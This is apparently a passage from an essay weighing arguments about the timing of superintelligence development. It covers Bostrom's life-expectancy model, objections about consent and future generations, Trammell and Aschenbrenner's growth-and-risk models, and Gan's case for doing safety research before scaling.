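A patient who chooses surgery risks only one life. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. He also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He expects that hardly anyone would accept a 20% risk of an AI catastrophe, or even a 1% risk, for a chance to live to 1,000.

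The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, which a count of their own life-years leaves out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought the standpoint was a bad basis for public decisions. He argued that if any earlier generation had followed it, they would have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

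Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view may deserve some weight within a more complicated position, but that he doesn't hold it as his overall view. He also thinks governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. A reader who favours faster AI development cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked in the plainest way didn't find extinction uniquely bad. That is some evidence against Häggström's view of what people want, but it doesn't show that they would accept a high risk of dying themselves.

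Even a little concern for future generations delays the launch a lot. One reader reran the simplest timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the launch moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

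The same reader pointed out that killing 97% of people for certain would also be acceptable under the first calculation if the remaining 3% could live 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. Yet it would be better for humanity's future than a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the calculation measures only the effect on life expectancy, and that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance.

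Other readers objected that the rich might keep the treatments for themselves. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk in the first calculation would fall from 97% to 77%. Readers also objected that some outcomes may be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

People might also get longer lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would matter. In one case with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the ordinary death rate drops to the level he expects after superintelligence. But as one reader complained, he never estimates how likely such a drop is. He told readers that progress against ageing has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it does, people could have some of the benefit before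 taking the biggest risk, which is a reason to work on that kind of AI first.

### Growth as a way out of danger

A different case for speed puts long-term survival first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask how the pace of technological progress affects the chance that civilisation ever destroys itself. In their first model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, so

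total risk = the sum, over all levels, of yearly risk × years spent at that level.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage with a risk of catastrophe of 0.5% a year, after which the risk is negligible. If the stage lasts 40 years, the chance of surviving it is 0.995⁴⁰, or 82%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 20 years and the chance is 90%. Faster progress brings the danger sooner, so people at the time may think it has made things worse, but it also ends the danger sooner. Stopping progress during this stage would eventually be fatal, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe nearly certain if it never falls. The same would be true at any speed of progress if no technology could lower the risk.

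This says nothing about why later technology should be safer. The second model develops Aschenbrenner's earlier idea that richer societies spend more on safety.

Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of the share of output that people consume. If technology becomes four times as productive and people still consume everything, the risk quadruples. If they consume only 40% and give up the rest for safety, the risk is 4 × 0.4² = 0.64 times what it was, and they still consume 1.6 times as much as before. A society that chooses well may therefore see the risk rise at first, while people are poor, and fall later. If people expect faster growth, they also value the future more, which gives them a reason to spend more on safety now.

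Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this model withstands Thorstad's criticism of an earlier draft. They also describe cases where their result fails. If each new technology carries its own one-time risk, developing them all sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never developing the most dangerous ones would lower it. The result can also fail if acceleration directly adds to the risk, or if governments make such bad choices that greater wealth doesn't make people safer.

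The result may also fail if only some technologies speed up. In one of their examples, the yearly risk is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. The divisor represents protective measures that improve at the same rate however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, total risk is finite, and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows as 1 + t to the power 1.5, total risk is infinite and the chance is zero.

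Their argument conflicts least with the case for waiting on AI here. Superintelligence poses mainly a transition risk, and hastening it may not hasten the safety research it needs. Someone can consistently want faster progress in general and slower progress towards superintelligence. The argument conflicts more with the position of campaigners who would slow all technology, or halt AI for so long that other dangers add up.

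### AI's own state risk

AI also creates a state risk, because a powerful system can do harm for as long as it runs, even if nobody builds a stronger one. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that slowing development adds months of this risk, while the risk of each step up in ability stays the same unless safety research improves. This is a problem for Bostrom's plan of hurrying to powerful AI and pausing there, because the pause would come when the state risk from AI is already high. Bostrom allows for that possibility and finds that it makes the best pause shorter.

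Gan, an economist, takes most of his numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk and delay development by no more than a year. Without new safety research, the final system's risk would be 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction about 17 months.

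His solution is to do the safety research first. The company's computing power quadruples in a year, so after waiting a year it can repeat the original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on more safety research. In the least favourable case in which this plan lets the regulator keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is much less productive than in that case, the regulator can't keep both promises, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

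On these numbers, waiting a year is better even for people alive today. At Bostrom's death rate, 2.5% of them would die during that year, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 25% to 92%.

### How much depends on future generations?

The table shows the same reasoning for a launch risk that starts at 20%. The last row counts only humanity's survival, on the assumption that humanity faces a state risk of 0.1% a year that only superintelligence can end.

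| What counts | Yearly loss from waiting | Wait if safety never improves | Wait if the risk falls 10% a year | Wait if the risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | None | 8 months | 1.3 years |
| People alive today, at the current death rate | 0.76% | None | 11 years | 1.8 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | None | 29 years | 2.7 years |

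If safety improves very fast, someone who cares only about people alive today and someone who cares only about humanity's survival would want advanced AI to arrive at dates less than a year and a half apart. If safety improves by a tenth each year, their preferred dates may be decades apart, and no evidence about AI would settle the difference. But more than a third of that gap comes from the death rate in the first two rows, which is a factual question.

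Other questions of fact are how large the launch risk is, how fast research lowers it, whether a pause would hold, whether everyone would get the cures, and whether anything else could end the state risk. A state risk of 0.1% a year would take 223 years to add up to a single gamble of 20%. If people expect better treaties or defences to remove most of that risk well before then, those who care only about survival shouldn't launch just because safety research has stalled.

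People may want advanced AI to arrive at different times for their own sake, even if they agree on questions of value such as whether to count people who don't yet exist, how much to discount later years, and how much priority to give the worst off. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after superintelligence, so a few years' delay does her almost no harm in his simplest model. Her grandfather may not live through an 11-year wait. The old and the sick have the most to lose from a long delay. If governments ever held the vote that Häggström wants, the youngest people affected would be too young to take part.
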